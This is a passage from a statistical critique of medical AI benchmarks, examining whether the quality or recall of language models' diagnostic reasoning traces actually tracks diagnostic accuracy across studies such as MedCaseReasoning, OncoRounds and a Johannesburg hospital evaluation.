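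Some models with nearly identical recall differ widely in diagnostic accuracy. m1-7b-23k covered 49.5% of the doctors' reasons and the fine-tuned Llama covered 48.5%, but ten-attempt accuracy was 29.1% for m1-7b-23k and 47.9% for the Llama. The fine-tuned MedReason-8B had slightly higher ten-attempt accuracy than DeepSeek-R1, although its recall was 12 points lower.

### Related models and differences in size

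The *p*-values and the confidence interval assume that the models are independent, but several share a base model. Four of the eight come from Llama-3.1-8B: the original, MedReason-8B, and a fine-tuned version of each. Another two are Qwen-2.5-7B before and after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's knowledge, so the two are likely to do well or badly together.

Averaging each family into a single point leaves four points: the Llama family, the Qwen-2.5-7B pair, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Their correlation is still positive, at 0.77, but with only four points it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

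The fine-tuned models are also limited as evidence, because the same training taught them to write the kind of reasons that score well on recall and raised their accuracy. Their results are more informative about the effects of that training than about whether higher recall would indicate the better of two models that had not been trained this way.

Comparing only the six models that Wu and colleagues did not train avoids this problem and gives a correlation of 0.77. But most of that correlation comes from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are much larger than the other four and lead on both measures. The other four each have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the correlation among them is 0.06. Of these four, MedReason-8B has the highest ten-attempt accuracy but the second-lowest recall.

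Four models are too few to show that recall and accuracy are unrelated among small models. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the overall correlation may exist because larger and better-trained models tend to do better at most things, including recall and diagnosis. If so, recall could still be a decent sign of general ability, but it would add little for someone who already knew that one model was far larger. A hospital choosing between two small models of similar size would need evidence that recall distinguishes between such models, which this correlation doesn't provide.

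### How scoring a correct trace affects the correlation

Some of the correlation also comes from the way Wu and colleagues chose which traces to score, since they used a correct trace whenever one of a model's ten attempts had produced one. Let *A* be a model's ten-attempt accuracy, which is also the share of cases where a correct trace is available. If its correct traces cover a share *k* of the reference reasons on average and its wrong traces cover a share *w*, its recall is

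*RR* = *kA* + *w*(1 − *A*) = *w* + (*k* − *w*)*A*

Suppose that *k* and *w* are the same for every model, and that *k* is larger. Recall then rises linearly with accuracy, and the correlation between them is exactly 1. Yet the models differ only in how often they are right, not in how thoroughly they reason when they are right or when they are wrong.

This could in principle explain a strong correlation by itself, but with the same hypothetical values as before, *k* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.4, it would account for only a small part of the range in recall. Ten-attempt accuracy ranges from 28.7% to 50.1% across the eight models, so recall would range from 45.7% to 50.0%. Actual recall ranges from 32.4% to 64.2%, which is more than seven times as wide.

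Even if correct traces covered every reason and wrong traces covered none, recall would vary across models by only 21.4 points, the same as accuracy. The observed spread is 31.8 points, so the models must differ in how many reasons they cover even when the outcome is the same. This is encouraging because it means recall scores are not simply another measure of accuracy.

The selection rule can still strengthen the correlation somewhat. These values of *k* and *w* imply an increase in each of the eight recall scores. Subtracting those increases lowers the correlation with ten-attempt accuracy from 0.71 to 0.67 and raises the *p*-value to about 0.07. This small change would have been enough to put the published result's *p*-value above the 5% significance threshold.

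Single-attempt accuracy is the safer comparison because the selection rule depends on whether any of ten attempts succeeded, not how often a typical attempt does. For the eight models, recall correlates slightly more strongly with single-attempt accuracy, at 0.77. The two accuracy measures are closely related (*r* = 0.92), so this isn't an independent check, but the result makes it unlikely that the selection rule is the main source of the correlation.

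### Rating the quality of the reasoning

A larger, more recent comparison uses a different measure of reasoning. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on OncoRounds, a set of 20 cases of serious blood disorders, mostly cancers. A haematologist invented the cases, so the models could not have seen them in training.

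In OncoRounds, unlike MedCaseReasoning, the model has to request the evidence. It receives a short description of the patient and can request one item at a time, such as a blood count or a biopsy. When it is ready, it commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. It does this three times per case, first for an outpatient visit, then for the hospital admission, and finally when the genetic results are available. Overall accuracy is the average of the scores for diagnosis, alternatives and treatment, with half credit for partly correct answers.

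Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reasoning traces of the 17 models whose full traces were available, using an adapted version of R-IDEA, a ten-point scale that medical educators developed for trainees' admission notes. The scale gives up to four points for summarising the patient's situation, and up to two each for the differential diagnosis, the explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the discussion of alternatives and contrary evidence. The grader rates the overall quality of the writing without checking it against a clinician's list of reasons, so R-IDEA doesn't measure recall.

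Braitsch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between a model's average R-IDEA score and its overall accuracy (*p* = 0.02). Recalculating from the published scores gives 0.55. They write in the abstract that the reasoning scores "decorrelated from accuracy", which contradicts this result and their later conclusion that reasoning quality contributes to diagnostic outcomes.

The abstract seems to confuse a difference in level between trace quality and accuracy with a lack of correlation. About 91% of the traces scored at least 6 out of 10, the proposed threshold for high-quality reasoning, while average accuracy across all 32 models was only 56%. So traces that looked good often accompanied wrong or incomplete answers. But trace quality and accuracy were still moderately correlated across models.

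Overall accuracy and R-IDEA both reward a good list of alternative diagnoses, but this overlap probably doesn't explain their correlation. The recalculated correlation between R-IDEA and the diagnosis score alone is slightly higher, at 0.61.

The correlations depend more on the least accurate models. Qwen3 Next 80B, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS 20B have the lowest overall accuracy of the 17, and all three have below-average R-IDEA scores. Without them, the correlation between R-IDEA and overall accuracy falls from 0.55 to 0.17, and the correlation between R-IDEA and the diagnosis score falls from 0.61 to 0.41. Removing the weakest models narrows the range of scores, which tends to weaken any correlation. Even so, R-IDEA seems better at separating weak models from capable ones than at ranking the capable ones.

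Braitsch and colleagues single out GPT-OSS 120B as an outlier because it scored 8.90 for reasoning but only 56.4% for accuracy. Its accuracy is about 5 points below a straight line fitted to the 17 models, but other models are further from the line. Qwen3 Next 80B is about 14 points below it. MiniMax M2.1 is about 10 points above it, having ranked second of all 32 models for accuracy but 12th of 17 for reasoning.

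The grader may also have inflated the correlation by preferring reasoning written in its own style. Claude Opus 4.6 graded its own traces, and three of the four highest R-IDEA scores went to Claude models, which were also among the most accurate. But not all Claude models scored highly, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 coming 11th and Claude Haiku 4.5 14th. Without the five Claude models, the correlation with overall accuracy is 0.47, so self-preference is unlikely to explain all of it. The researchers checked a sample of 50 of the 1,008 grades but don't report how often they agreed with the grader.

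Overall accuracy was more closely related to the share of the available information that a model requested, with a correlation of 0.69 across all 32 models. Models obtained about 57% of the available items in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, often answering without seeing the genetic results that determine treatment. A model can reason well from the evidence it has and still be wrong because it didn't request the decisive test. MedCaseReasoning gives the model the whole case at once, so its accuracy and recall scores don't measure how well a model chooses what information to request.

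### Higher recall with lower accuracy

On the MedCaseReasoning test cases, however, MedGuideX-9B had higher recall than GPT-5.0 (62.8% against 50.8%) but lower accuracy (41.4% against 55.0%). Two models can't establish a correlation, but choosing between these two by recall would mean choosing the one with accuracy 13.6 percentage points lower. The selection rule, which prefers correct traces, doesn't explain this result, because each model gave only one answer per case.

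*MedGuideX* also asked two practising physicians which model reasoned better on 30 of these cases, chosen because both models had diagnosed them correctly. The physicians didn't know which model had written which answer, and the answers appeared in random order. Each physician judged 20 cases, including ten that both judged, for 40 comparisons in total.

| Which answer was better? | MedGuideX-9B | GPT-5.0 | Same |
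|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the evidence in the case | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Medically sound and consistent | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Complete | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clear and focused | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The paper reports these results as win rates that exclude ties, which makes some look more decisive than they were. For example, MedGuideX-9B's 85% win rate for use of the evidence comes from 20 of 40 comparisons, and the physicians saw no difference in the other 20. Its lead on completeness is clear whether or not ties are counted.

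Completeness is also the quality closest to recall, so the physicians' judgments of completeness give the recall scores some support. The physicians mostly preferred MedGuideX-9B for soundness too, which recall doesn't measure. This is some evidence that a model can make fewer correct diagnoses than another but explain them better.

A sample page from the questionnaire casts some doubt on how well the design controlled for accuracy. The correct diagnosis on that page is hyperlipemic abdominal crisis, in which very high levels of fat in the blood cause severe pain without inflammation of the pancreas. One of the two answers wrongly gives acute pancreatitis. The page may be only an illustration, but if it is real, the automatic judge had accepted a wrong diagnosis, and the physicians, who could see the correct one, may have rated the reasoning lower because its conclusion was wrong.

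The two models' visible reasoning was not really comparable either. Both received the same request to write out their reasoning before the diagnosis, with a limit of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). For MedGuideX-9B, the researchers switched off the separate thinking mode of the model it was built from, so the visible text was all the reasoning it wrote, but GPT-5.0 may have done much of its reasoning without showing it.

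The paper prints both models' answers to three cases. GPT-5.0's reasoning is about 60 words long in each case, while MedGuideX-9B's is about 200 words or more. The researchers chose these cases because MedGuideX-9B was right and GPT-5.0 was wrong, so the answers may not be typical of those the physicians saw. But if the difference in length is similar in other cases, it could account for much of the gap in recall and in the completeness judgments.

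These three cases also show why covering more reasons need not lead to better diagnoses. In each one, GPT-5.0 mentioned the correct disease in its short explanation but rejected it. One patient was a woman with an unrepaired heart defect, bad teeth and a sudden loss of blood supply to part of a kidney. She had infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining that can send infected clots to other organs. GPT-5.0 gave too much weight to her lack of fever and classic signs, and diagnosed an ordinary clot instead. A longer explanation could have covered more of the doctors' reasons without correcting that error.

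### Ranking models by reasoning and by answers

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* reports a similar reversal on MedThink-Bench, where the reasoning score is the share of experts' solution steps that a model's explanation covers. Of the twelve models tested, OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, choosing the correct answer 69.2% of the time. Two open medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B and MedGemma-27B, were correct 49.0% and 38.4% of the time, but both scored higher than o3 for reasoning, with MedGemma-27B first and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B second.

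MedGemma-27B's result is especially odd because it covered about three quarters of the experts' steps but chose the correct option in fewer than 40% of the questions. The researchers estimated that about a quarter of the questions were in its training data, more than for any other model they checked. That exposure can't explain the result, since it should have raised the model's accuracy. On a subset of questions without signs of exposure, its accuracy fell while its reasoning score barely changed.

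The researchers suggest that recall and accuracy don't match because models sometimes reach wrong answers through partly valid reasoning and right answers through flawed reasoning. Either pattern could reverse a ranking only if it affected some models much more than others. A simpler possibility is that the scoring missed some correct answers. It used fixed text-matching rules to extract each model's final choice, so an answer in an unexpected format would have counted as wrong even if the reasoning was sound.

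The researchers picked these three models to illustrate the mismatch, and the main text gives no accuracy figures for the other nine, so the reversal doesn't show that the two rankings disagree overall. The order of the leading models by reasoning is also uncertain. The preprint of *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* reports LLM-judge scores of 76.9% for MedGemma-27B, 73.7% for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B and 72.7% for DeepSeek-R1, with overlapping confidence intervals. It also describes Qwen3-32B as significantly better than DeepSeek-R1, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-R1's third place.

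In both reversals, the more accurate model is from OpenAI, and its full reasoning is hidden. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that thorough reasoning and accurate diagnosis are unrelated.

Hidden reasoning also affects the correlation of 0.710, because it kept o3 out of the calculation. Adding o3, which had a ten-attempt accuracy of 64.5%, to the eight models would lower the correlation to 0.51 if its recall were 50%, close to GPT-5.0's score for visible reasoning. If o3's full trace covered 75% of the doctors' reasons, the correlation would rise to 0.85.

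## Whether correct answers come with better reasoning, case by case

A correlation between models' averages, such as the 0.710 that Wu and colleagues found, can help someone choose a model, but a doctor reading a single answer can't use it to judge whether thorough reasoning makes that answer more likely to be right. Three invented models show how little such a correlation implies about individual cases.

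| | Accuracy | Recall on correct answers | Recall on wrong answers | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 30% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **Model Y** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Model Z** | 70% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Across models, average recall rises linearly with accuracy, so the model-level correlation is exactly 1. But each model covers the same share of the doctors' reasons whether its answer is right or wrong, so the case-level correlation within each model is zero. If a reader already knows which model wrote an answer, the answer's recall doesn't help them judge whether it is correct.

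The averages could be the same even if higher recall went with wrong answers. Suppose each model covers 20 percentage points fewer of the reasons when its answer is right than when it is wrong: 26% against 46% for Model X, 40% against 60% for Model Y, and 54% against 74% for Model Z. Average recall is still 40%, 50% and 60%, and the model-level correlation is still 1.

Pooling answers from different models can also create a misleading case-level result. If each model in the table answers 100 cases, average recall is 52.7% for the 150 correct answers and 47.3% for the 150 wrong ones. The gap appears only because more of the correct answers come from Model Z and more of the wrong ones come from Model X.

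The real scores are just as ambiguous. For DeepSeek-R1, Wu and colleagues scored a correct trace in 48% of cases and a wrong one in the rest, and recall averaged 64.2%. That average could come from correct traces that cover 75% of the reasons and wrong ones that cover 54%, or equally from correct traces that cover 54% and wrong ones that cover 74%.

### A close link in hospital records

The strongest evidence that models reason better in the cases they diagnose correctly comes from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*. The study used the records of 300 patients at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. For each patient, two senior specialists agreed on a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a written explanation. Ten models received the same clinical notes, laboratory results and scans, and each gave one answer with its reasons.

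A jury of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for diagnosis and separately for reasoning, using the panel's work as the reference. The researchers averaged the three jurors' scores. Across 3,033 answers, the diagnosis and reasoning scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85, a measure that compares the rank order of scores instead of their exact values. The two scores never differed by three points or more.

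The reported total of 3,033 answers exceeds the 3,000 that ten models could give for 300 patients. The paper's counts for each model add up to only 2,734, mainly because some models couldn't accept records with many images. The extra 299 may be diagnoses by the hospital's own doctors, since the jury scored 300 of those too, but they came without any reasoning to score. Even if a tenth of the points don't belong in the correlation, it would very likely remain strong without them.

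Differences between the models can't explain the correlation of 0.85 across individual answers either. The models' average diagnosis scores ranged only from 2.91 to 3.36, which is far too narrow a range to produce a correlation that strong.

Differences between patients could explain much more of the 0.85. Both the diagnosis and the argument for it are easier for a textbook stroke than for an obscure case. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same patients, with a typical correlation of about 0.59 between two models' overall scores. So the 0.85 partly reflects differences in how hard the cases were, and it doesn't show that models with the right diagnosis reasoned better than the others on the same patient.

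The result doesn't support the researchers' further conclusion that it "rules out superficial pattern-matching". A model could recognise a disease from a familiar combination of symptoms, then write the standard textbook case for it, and score highly on both diagnosis and reasoning.

### How a shared reference ties the two scores together

A bigger problem with the 0.85 is that the panel's explanation supports the panel's own diagnosis. A model that reaches a different diagnosis will usually give reasons for that one instead, and so lose points for both its diagnosis and its reasoning.

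The invented patient with an aortic dissection shows how this works. Suppose that the reference reasons in his case are:

1. Sudden pain that spreads to the back suggests dissection.
2. The difference in blood pressure between the arms suggests dissection.
3. The normal ECG and blood test count against a heart attack.

Model B diagnosed dissection from two false claims: that such pain occurs only in dissection and that a normal ECG rules out a heart attack. A lenient judge would probably credit it with the first and third reasons, for a recall of 67%. Model C answered "heart attack" but reasoned soundly. It gets credit for the second reason because it listed dissection as a possible explanation for the difference between the arms. It misses the third because it stated, correctly, that normal early tests don't exclude a heart attack. Its recall is 33%, half that of Model B, although its reasoning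 is better.

The problem is probably worse in MedCaseReasoning, where most of the reference reasons that Wu and colleagues print are grounds for rejecting a rival disease. If a case has three such reasons, each against a different rival, a model that diagnoses one of those rivals will normally miss the reason for rejecting it. Its recall will then be at most 67%, however well it handled the rest of the case.

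Some of this dependence is legitimate, since failing to reject the wrong disease is often a real failure of reasoning. But the dependence also means that correct answers would tend to have higher recall even if the models reasoned just as carefully when they were wrong. A correlation between recall and correctness is therefore weak evidence that careful reasoning leads to correct answers.

The Johannesburg study describes the jury's task in two incompatible ways, so it is hard to say how strongly the reference tied the two scores together. Its scoring criteria define good reasoning as matching the panel's causal story and key findings, but its methods section states that the jurors had no access to the panel's reasoning. If they didn't, they had little to judge by except whether the argument led to the panel's diagnosis, and the two scores measured nearly the same thing.

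### Judges who score both qualities

Using the same judges for both scores can raise the correlation further, because a judge who has just seen a correct diagnosis may rate the reasoning behind it more generously (a halo effect). The jury's diagnosis scores correlated at 0.85 with its own reasoning scores, but at only 0.68 with the specialists' diagnosis scores for the same answers. The jury's reasoning scores correlated at 0.66 with the specialists' reasoning scores.

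Either a halo effect or inconsistent scoring by the specialists would produce this pattern. When separate human panels rescored 30 of the answers, their scores correlated with the original panels' scores at only 0.40 for diagnosis and 0.31 for reasoning.

The specialists, too, may have rated reasoning more highly when the diagnosis was correct. In one of the two cases printed in the paper, a stroke, the panel reasoned that weakness worse in the arm than in the leg pointed to the left middle cerebral artery, and that the CT scan showed no bleeding. The model correctly diagnosed an ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. But it did not identify the artery, and it wrote only that the CT images "would help rule out haemorrhage" without stating what they showed. The panel still gave the model's reasoning 5 out of 5.

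Mistakes in the reference diagnoses also push both scores in the same direction. The hospital study's most senior specialists re-diagnosed the 20 patients on whom the models and the original panels disagreed most. Judged against these new diagnoses, nine of the ten models did better than the original panels. The researchers picked these patients because of the disagreement, so the result doesn't show that the panels were usually wrong. But wherever a panel was wrong, a model with the right diagnosis probably lost points for both its diagnosis and its reasoning.

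Ajmal M. and colleagues found a somewhat weaker link when people rated the answers. They prepared five versions of each of their 40 rare cases, from the full description to one without the most telling clues. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, answered all 200 versions. Two doctors and two senior medical interns rated the answers on seven qualities. The Spearman correlation between diagnostic accuracy and depth of justification was 0.692.

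This correlation has some of the same weaknesses, because the same people rated both qualities and removing clues makes both worse. GPT-4o-mini's justifications never scored below 0.50 out of 1, even when the diagnosis was wrong, whereas HuatuoGPT's often scored 0.25. Although GPT-4o-mini was more accurate overall, its justifications would give a doctor less warning of a wrong diagnosis.

Automatic judges did badly on the same material. HuatuoGPT diagnosed one patient with duodenal atresia, a blockage just beyond the stomach, when the blockage was at the stomach's outlet. The experts gave the diagnosis 0, but automatic judges gave it full marks even though they had been given the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, passed 47.9% of the 142 outputs that the experts had marked as failures. If a fluent argument raises a judge's scores this easily, the judge will overrate the diagnosis and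 the reasoning together, making them look more closely linked than they are. The Johannesburg jury used much stronger models, so its error rate was probably lower.

A cleaner test would use separate judges. One would compare the diagnosis with the reference. The other would see only the patient's record and the model's reasoning, without the correct diagnosis, and decide whether each statement followed from the evidence.

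### Counting flaws among correct answers

Several studies that report a gap between diagnosis and reasoning count the reasoning flaws in correct answers. These counts show that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, but not whether sound reasoning is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

In the study by Jin and colleagues, for example, GPT-4V was right 81.6% of the time, and 35.5% of its correct answers had flawed rationales. If 90% of its wrong answers also had flawed rationales, an answer with a sound rationale would have a 97% chance of being right, against 64% for an answer with a flawed one. If only 35.5% of its wrong answers had flawed rationales, the chance would be 81.6% either way, and checking the rationale would not help a doctor decide whether to trust the answer. The reported 35.5% covers only correct answers, so it can't be used to tell which scenario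 is true. The headline figures in the residency-exam study by Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues have the same limitation.

Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scored the evidence for both right and wrong diagnoses. They tested 15 models on 468 cases, a quarter of which came from MedCaseReasoning. Each model started with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It could then request one item per turn from a simulated patient, such as the physical examination or a chest X-ray, for up to ten turns. Finally, it had to name a disease and list three pieces of supporting evidence.

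DeepSeek-V3, as the judge, gave full marks for evidence only if the model had obtained all three pieces during the conversation and they clearly supported the diagnosis. Unlike recall, this score doesn't require the model's argument to match a doctor's, so a model can score well with a wrong diagnosis. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the models tested, and it had complete evidence in 50.2% of cases but the correct diagnosis in 46.2%.

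Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite pattern, with a correct diagnosis in 49.4% of cases and complete evidence in 42.5%. Zhan and colleagues conclude that it gave a correct diagnosis without adequate evidence in about 7% of cases, but 7% is the minimum. The 42.5% includes cases with the wrong diagnosis, and each of those means that one more correct diagnosis lacked complete evidence.

At least 14% of Gemini's correct diagnoses lacked complete evidence (6.9 out of 49.4), and the true share could be much higher. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a much smaller model, the minimum is about 30% (7.1 out of 23.3). For nine of the 15 models the minimum is zero, because their evidence scores were at least as high as their accuracy. Zhan and colleagues calculated how often the diagnosis and the evidence were both fully correct, but they show the results only as bars in a chart.

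The totals also show how model averages can mislead. Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and evidence scores, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.94, far stronger than the one Wu and colleagues found for recall. Yet a substantial minority of one leading model's correct diagnoses still fell short on evidence.

The paper calls a correct diagnosis without complete evidence "hallucinated reasoning", which is too strong a term for many of these cases. A correct diagnosis backed by two excellent pieces of evidence and one weak piece misses full marks, but it isn't a guess. The results better support the claim that having to ask for information harms the reasoning more than the diagnosis. When models received the whole case at once, their accuracy was 12.75 percentage points higher on average and their evidence scores were 24.36 points higher.

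### The rheumatoid arthritis study

*Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognise rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease of the joints, from questionnaires that medical staff had filled in with patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India. The abstract reports that the best model was right about 95% of the time but that nearly 68% of its reasoning was incorrect.

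The two percentages come from different samples. The researchers measured accuracy on 60 patients, but the specialists rated explanations for only ten, five with the disease and five without. The specialists labelled each explanation correct, slightly flawed or seriously flawed. With ten patients, the share of flawed explanations for one model in one set-up must be a multiple of 10%, so 68% must be an average over several models or set-ups. The paper also describes the 68% in one place as a share of "reasoning tokens", but the specialists rated explanations.

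The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in four set-ups each, some with access to earlier patients' records and some with several rounds of checking.

| Set-up | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct diagnosis | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct reasoning | GPT-4o: correct diagnosis | GPT-4o: correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| With earlier records | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
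| Two rounds | 90% | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| Three rounds | 60% | 40% | 90% | 40% |

On its own, Gemini diagnosed nine of the ten patients correctly but gave a fully correct explanation for only one, so at least eight of its nine correct diagnoses came with flawed reasoning. If explanations with minor flaws count as acceptable, its reasoning score rises from 10% to 50%.

The accuracy figure is less impressive given that about 85% of the patients in the full dataset had rheumatoid arthritis. A program that always gave that answer would be right just as often without any reasoning. A model can be right for a bad reason far more easily on a yes-or-no question about one disease than on an open-ended question about the diagnosis.

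The models may also have been capable of better explanations. The prompts printed in the paper tell the model to write only a diagnosis, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained the reasoning. Both models are old. The study is good evidence that correct diagnoses can often come with bad explanations, but ten patients are far too few to estimate how often.

The result also depends on what the raters were asked to judge. *Sara* (Maharana, 2025), a workshop paper on a similar system for the same disease, also reports accuracy of up to 95%, but rheumatologists and medical interns judged that system's explanations "actionable" in 92% of cases. An explanation can be useful enough to act on and still contain a mistake, so the two results are compatible, though they give very different impressions of these systems.

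### The right disease in the trace but not in the answer

Good reasoning can also end in a wrong answer. Ajmal M. and colleagues use the term "reasoning-to-output mismatch" for cases where the trace contains the correct diagnosis but the final answer does not. They report this mismatch in 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers (59 of 86), or about 30% of all 200 answers. For HuatuoGPT, it occurred in 44 of 100 wrong answers, or 22% of the total.

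The percentages for each version of the cases are based on even smaller numbers. GPT-4o-mini's mismatch rate was 100% when it had the full case description, but it got only two of those 40 cases wrong.

When the correct diagnosis appears in the trace but the final answer is wrong, the model may have reasoned well and then slipped, or it may have rejected the right disease for a bad reason or never returned to it. The researchers used a program to check whether the correct diagnosis appeared in the trace, and a model that lists six possible diseases will often include the right one. Someone would have to read what the trace says about the disease to tell these cases apart.

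A trace that considers the right disease and the alternatives can include many of the doctors' reasons even if the model then chooses the wrong disease. This would weaken the link between reasoning recall and correct answers, but the mismatch rate can't show by how much because it covers only wrong answers.

### Final diagnoses and the steps before them

Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 standardised patient descriptions. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reported that the models were highly accurate on final diagnoses but did worse on differential diagnoses. Jiang and colleagues add that the models tended to settle on one disease when the evidence still allowed for several. They call Rao's study the clearest empirical argument available for scoring the steps of reasoning rather than the final answer.

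Language models score lower on differential diagnoses than on final diagnoses. This is a good reason to score the steps, but it is not evidence that correct diagnoses and poor differentials occur in the same cases. A differential gives a model more ways to lose points than a single answer does, and models produce it earlier, with less information about the patient. They could score lower on differentials even if every good differential was followed by the right diagnosis and every poor one by a wrong diagnosis.

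In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on common conditions. They divided US licensing-exam questions into steps such as the patient's history, the physical examination and the laboratory results, and clinicians wrote or checked a list of suspected diseases for each step. Models that did well on the complete questions did much worse at matching these lists. This study also compares two tasks, and several lists may be reasonable early in a case, so some mismatches may not be errors.

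### Comparing the shape of the reasoning

Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, compared correct and incorrect answers to the same cases, using a measure of how similar the reasoning traces were. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each diagnosed 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three different prompts. GPT-5.4 then turned each of the 750 traces into a graph in which the points were findings and diagnoses and the links were relations such as "supports" and "argues against".

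For each case, Patel compared the reasoning of pairs of models that were both right or both wrong. The average similarity was 0.488 for the 738 pairs that were both right and 0.484 for the 374 that were both wrong, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.25). If reaching the correct diagnosis required a particular line of reasoning, the pairs that were both right should have reasoned more alike, since there are many ways to go wrong.

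Patel takes this to mean that accuracy and the structure of reasoning are separate qualities. But the measure is too weak to support much of a conclusion. When Patel shuffled the labels on the graphs so that the medical content no longer made sense, the average similarity was still 0.466. About 89% of the typical score comes from the form of the graph, such as the mix of link types, and most of the rest comes from counting two graphs as alike when both lack a certain kind of label. Overlap in findings and diagnoses contributes about 0.3%.

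One model's traces for two clinically dissimilar cases had an average similarity of 0.472, almost as high as the scores for two models' traces about the same patient. The measure barely distinguishes traces about the same patient from traces about different patients, so it is unlikely to detect whether two traces contain the same argument.

Looking at the content alone doesn't solve this, because the extraction is unreliable. When GPT-5.4 processed the same trace twice, the content of the two graphs had an average similarity of only 0.43. Two identical graphs would usually score about 0.67, because the score averages the overlap in three kinds of label and most graphs lack one.

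Even a reliable measure of similarity would not measure quality, because two models can give different but equally good arguments for the same diagnosis, or make the same mistake. Patel's comparison also leaves out pairs in which one model was right and the other wrong, which would show more directly whether the reasoning differs when the outcomes differ.

### Right and wrong attempts at the same case

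The most informative comparison would be between a model's correct and incorrect attempts at the same case, for example over ten runs. Neither the model's general ability nor the difficulty of the case could then explain a difference in recall.

Wu and colleagues already have traces of this kind from their ten attempts per case, although they scored only one of the ten. DeepSeek-R1 was right at least once in 48% of cases. Its single-attempt accuracy was 32%, so it was right every time in at most about 32% of cases. At least 16% of the 897 test cases, or more than 140, therefore have both right and wrong attempts to compare.

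Even if researchers scored those traces, the reference list would still favor correct answers. They could reduce this advantage by recalculating recall without the reasons for rejecting any disease that the wrong attempts chose. If the correct attempts still covered more of the remaining reasons, that would be much better evidence of a link between thorough reasoning and correct diagnosis than any correlation between models.

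## How the length of the reasoning affects recall

A fair comparison of right and wrong attempts would also have to account for the length of the traces. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.790 between the average length of a model's traces and its recall (*p* = 0.0196), stronger than the 0.710 correlation between recall and accuracy. So a model may have high recall because it reasons thoroughly, or because it writes a lot and happens to mention more of the doctors' reasons.

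As with the 0.710, the *p*-value is consistent with a sample of eight models, and the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.19 to 0.96. If these are the same eight models as before, two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, could account for nearly all of the correlation. Their developers trained them to reason at length before answering, and they have the highest recall. If those two wrote equally long traces and the other six wrote equally short ones, the correlation between length and recall would be 0.79, the same as the published figure. The published correlation may therefore reflect a large gap between two kinds of model rather than a steady rise in recall as traces get longer.

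### How writing more raises recall

Suppose 20 diseases could explain a patient's symptoms, and the doctors' report discusses three of them as alternatives. A program that names five of the 20 at random will cover 25% of the doctors' alternatives on average. If it names 15, it will cover 75% on average, and its chance of naming all three rises from about 1% to 40%. The longer list doesn't reflect better reasoning, because the program uses no information about the patient in either case.

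Models do better than random at choosing which reasons to state, but a longer trace can still raise their recall, as it would if they chose at random, with diminishing returns. If each sentence of a trace independently has a 2% chance of stating a particular reason, a trace of *m* sentences will state it with probability 1 − 0.98ᵐ, which is 33% for 20 sentences, 70% for 60 and 91% for 120.

How far this applies to MedCaseReasoning depends on how much the judge requires beyond a mention. Its instructions require statements that give "the equivalent justification for the diagnosis", which a bare list of diseases would not satisfy. But in their fever example, mentioning the finding is enough. The only other example shows that a sore throat does not count as a fever, so neither covers how to match arguments against a rival disease.

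Some reference reasons may be little more than disease names, because the instructions for building the lists require the grounds for considering and excluding each disease only "if provided".

One case suggests that naming a disease isn't enough for the judge to credit a trace with the doctors' reason for rejecting it. When m1-7b-23k mistook adult-onset Still's disease for Rocky Mountain spotted fever, its trace almost certainly named the infection, but it got no credit for the doctors' argument against it. This is weak evidence about traces that list several diagnoses, because the model endorsed the disease that the doctors had rejected. The judge might be more likely to credit a trace that listed the infection as one possibility among several. A physician checked the judge's decisions, but this doesn't show whether listing a disease is enough either, since the task was to see whether the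 trace "considered" each reason.

A long trace also gives the judge more text in which to find a false match. The physician disagreed with only five of 89 decisions, so false matches probably add little to recall on average. The sample was too small to show whether they are more common in long traces.

Human raters can also find longer answers more complete without finding them more accurate. In *Punching Above Its Weight*, raters compared answers from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 to questions about pancreatic cancer. DeepSeek-R1's answers were more than twice as long, with a median of 544 characters against 248. Raters scored them as more comprehensive (a median of 5 against 4.5), but the accuracy ratings did not differ significantly.

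Even for a single model, the score depends on which text the grader reads. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) scored DeepSeek-R1's thinking and its final answer separately on the same cases. One reasoning score was higher for the thinking (67.6, compared with 54.9 for the answer), while another was higher for the answer (95.9, compared with 88.2 for the thinking).

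High recall doesn't require a long trace, though. In the Wilson disease case, the printed version of the fine-tuned Llama's trace covers all three of the doctors' alternatives in about 70 words.

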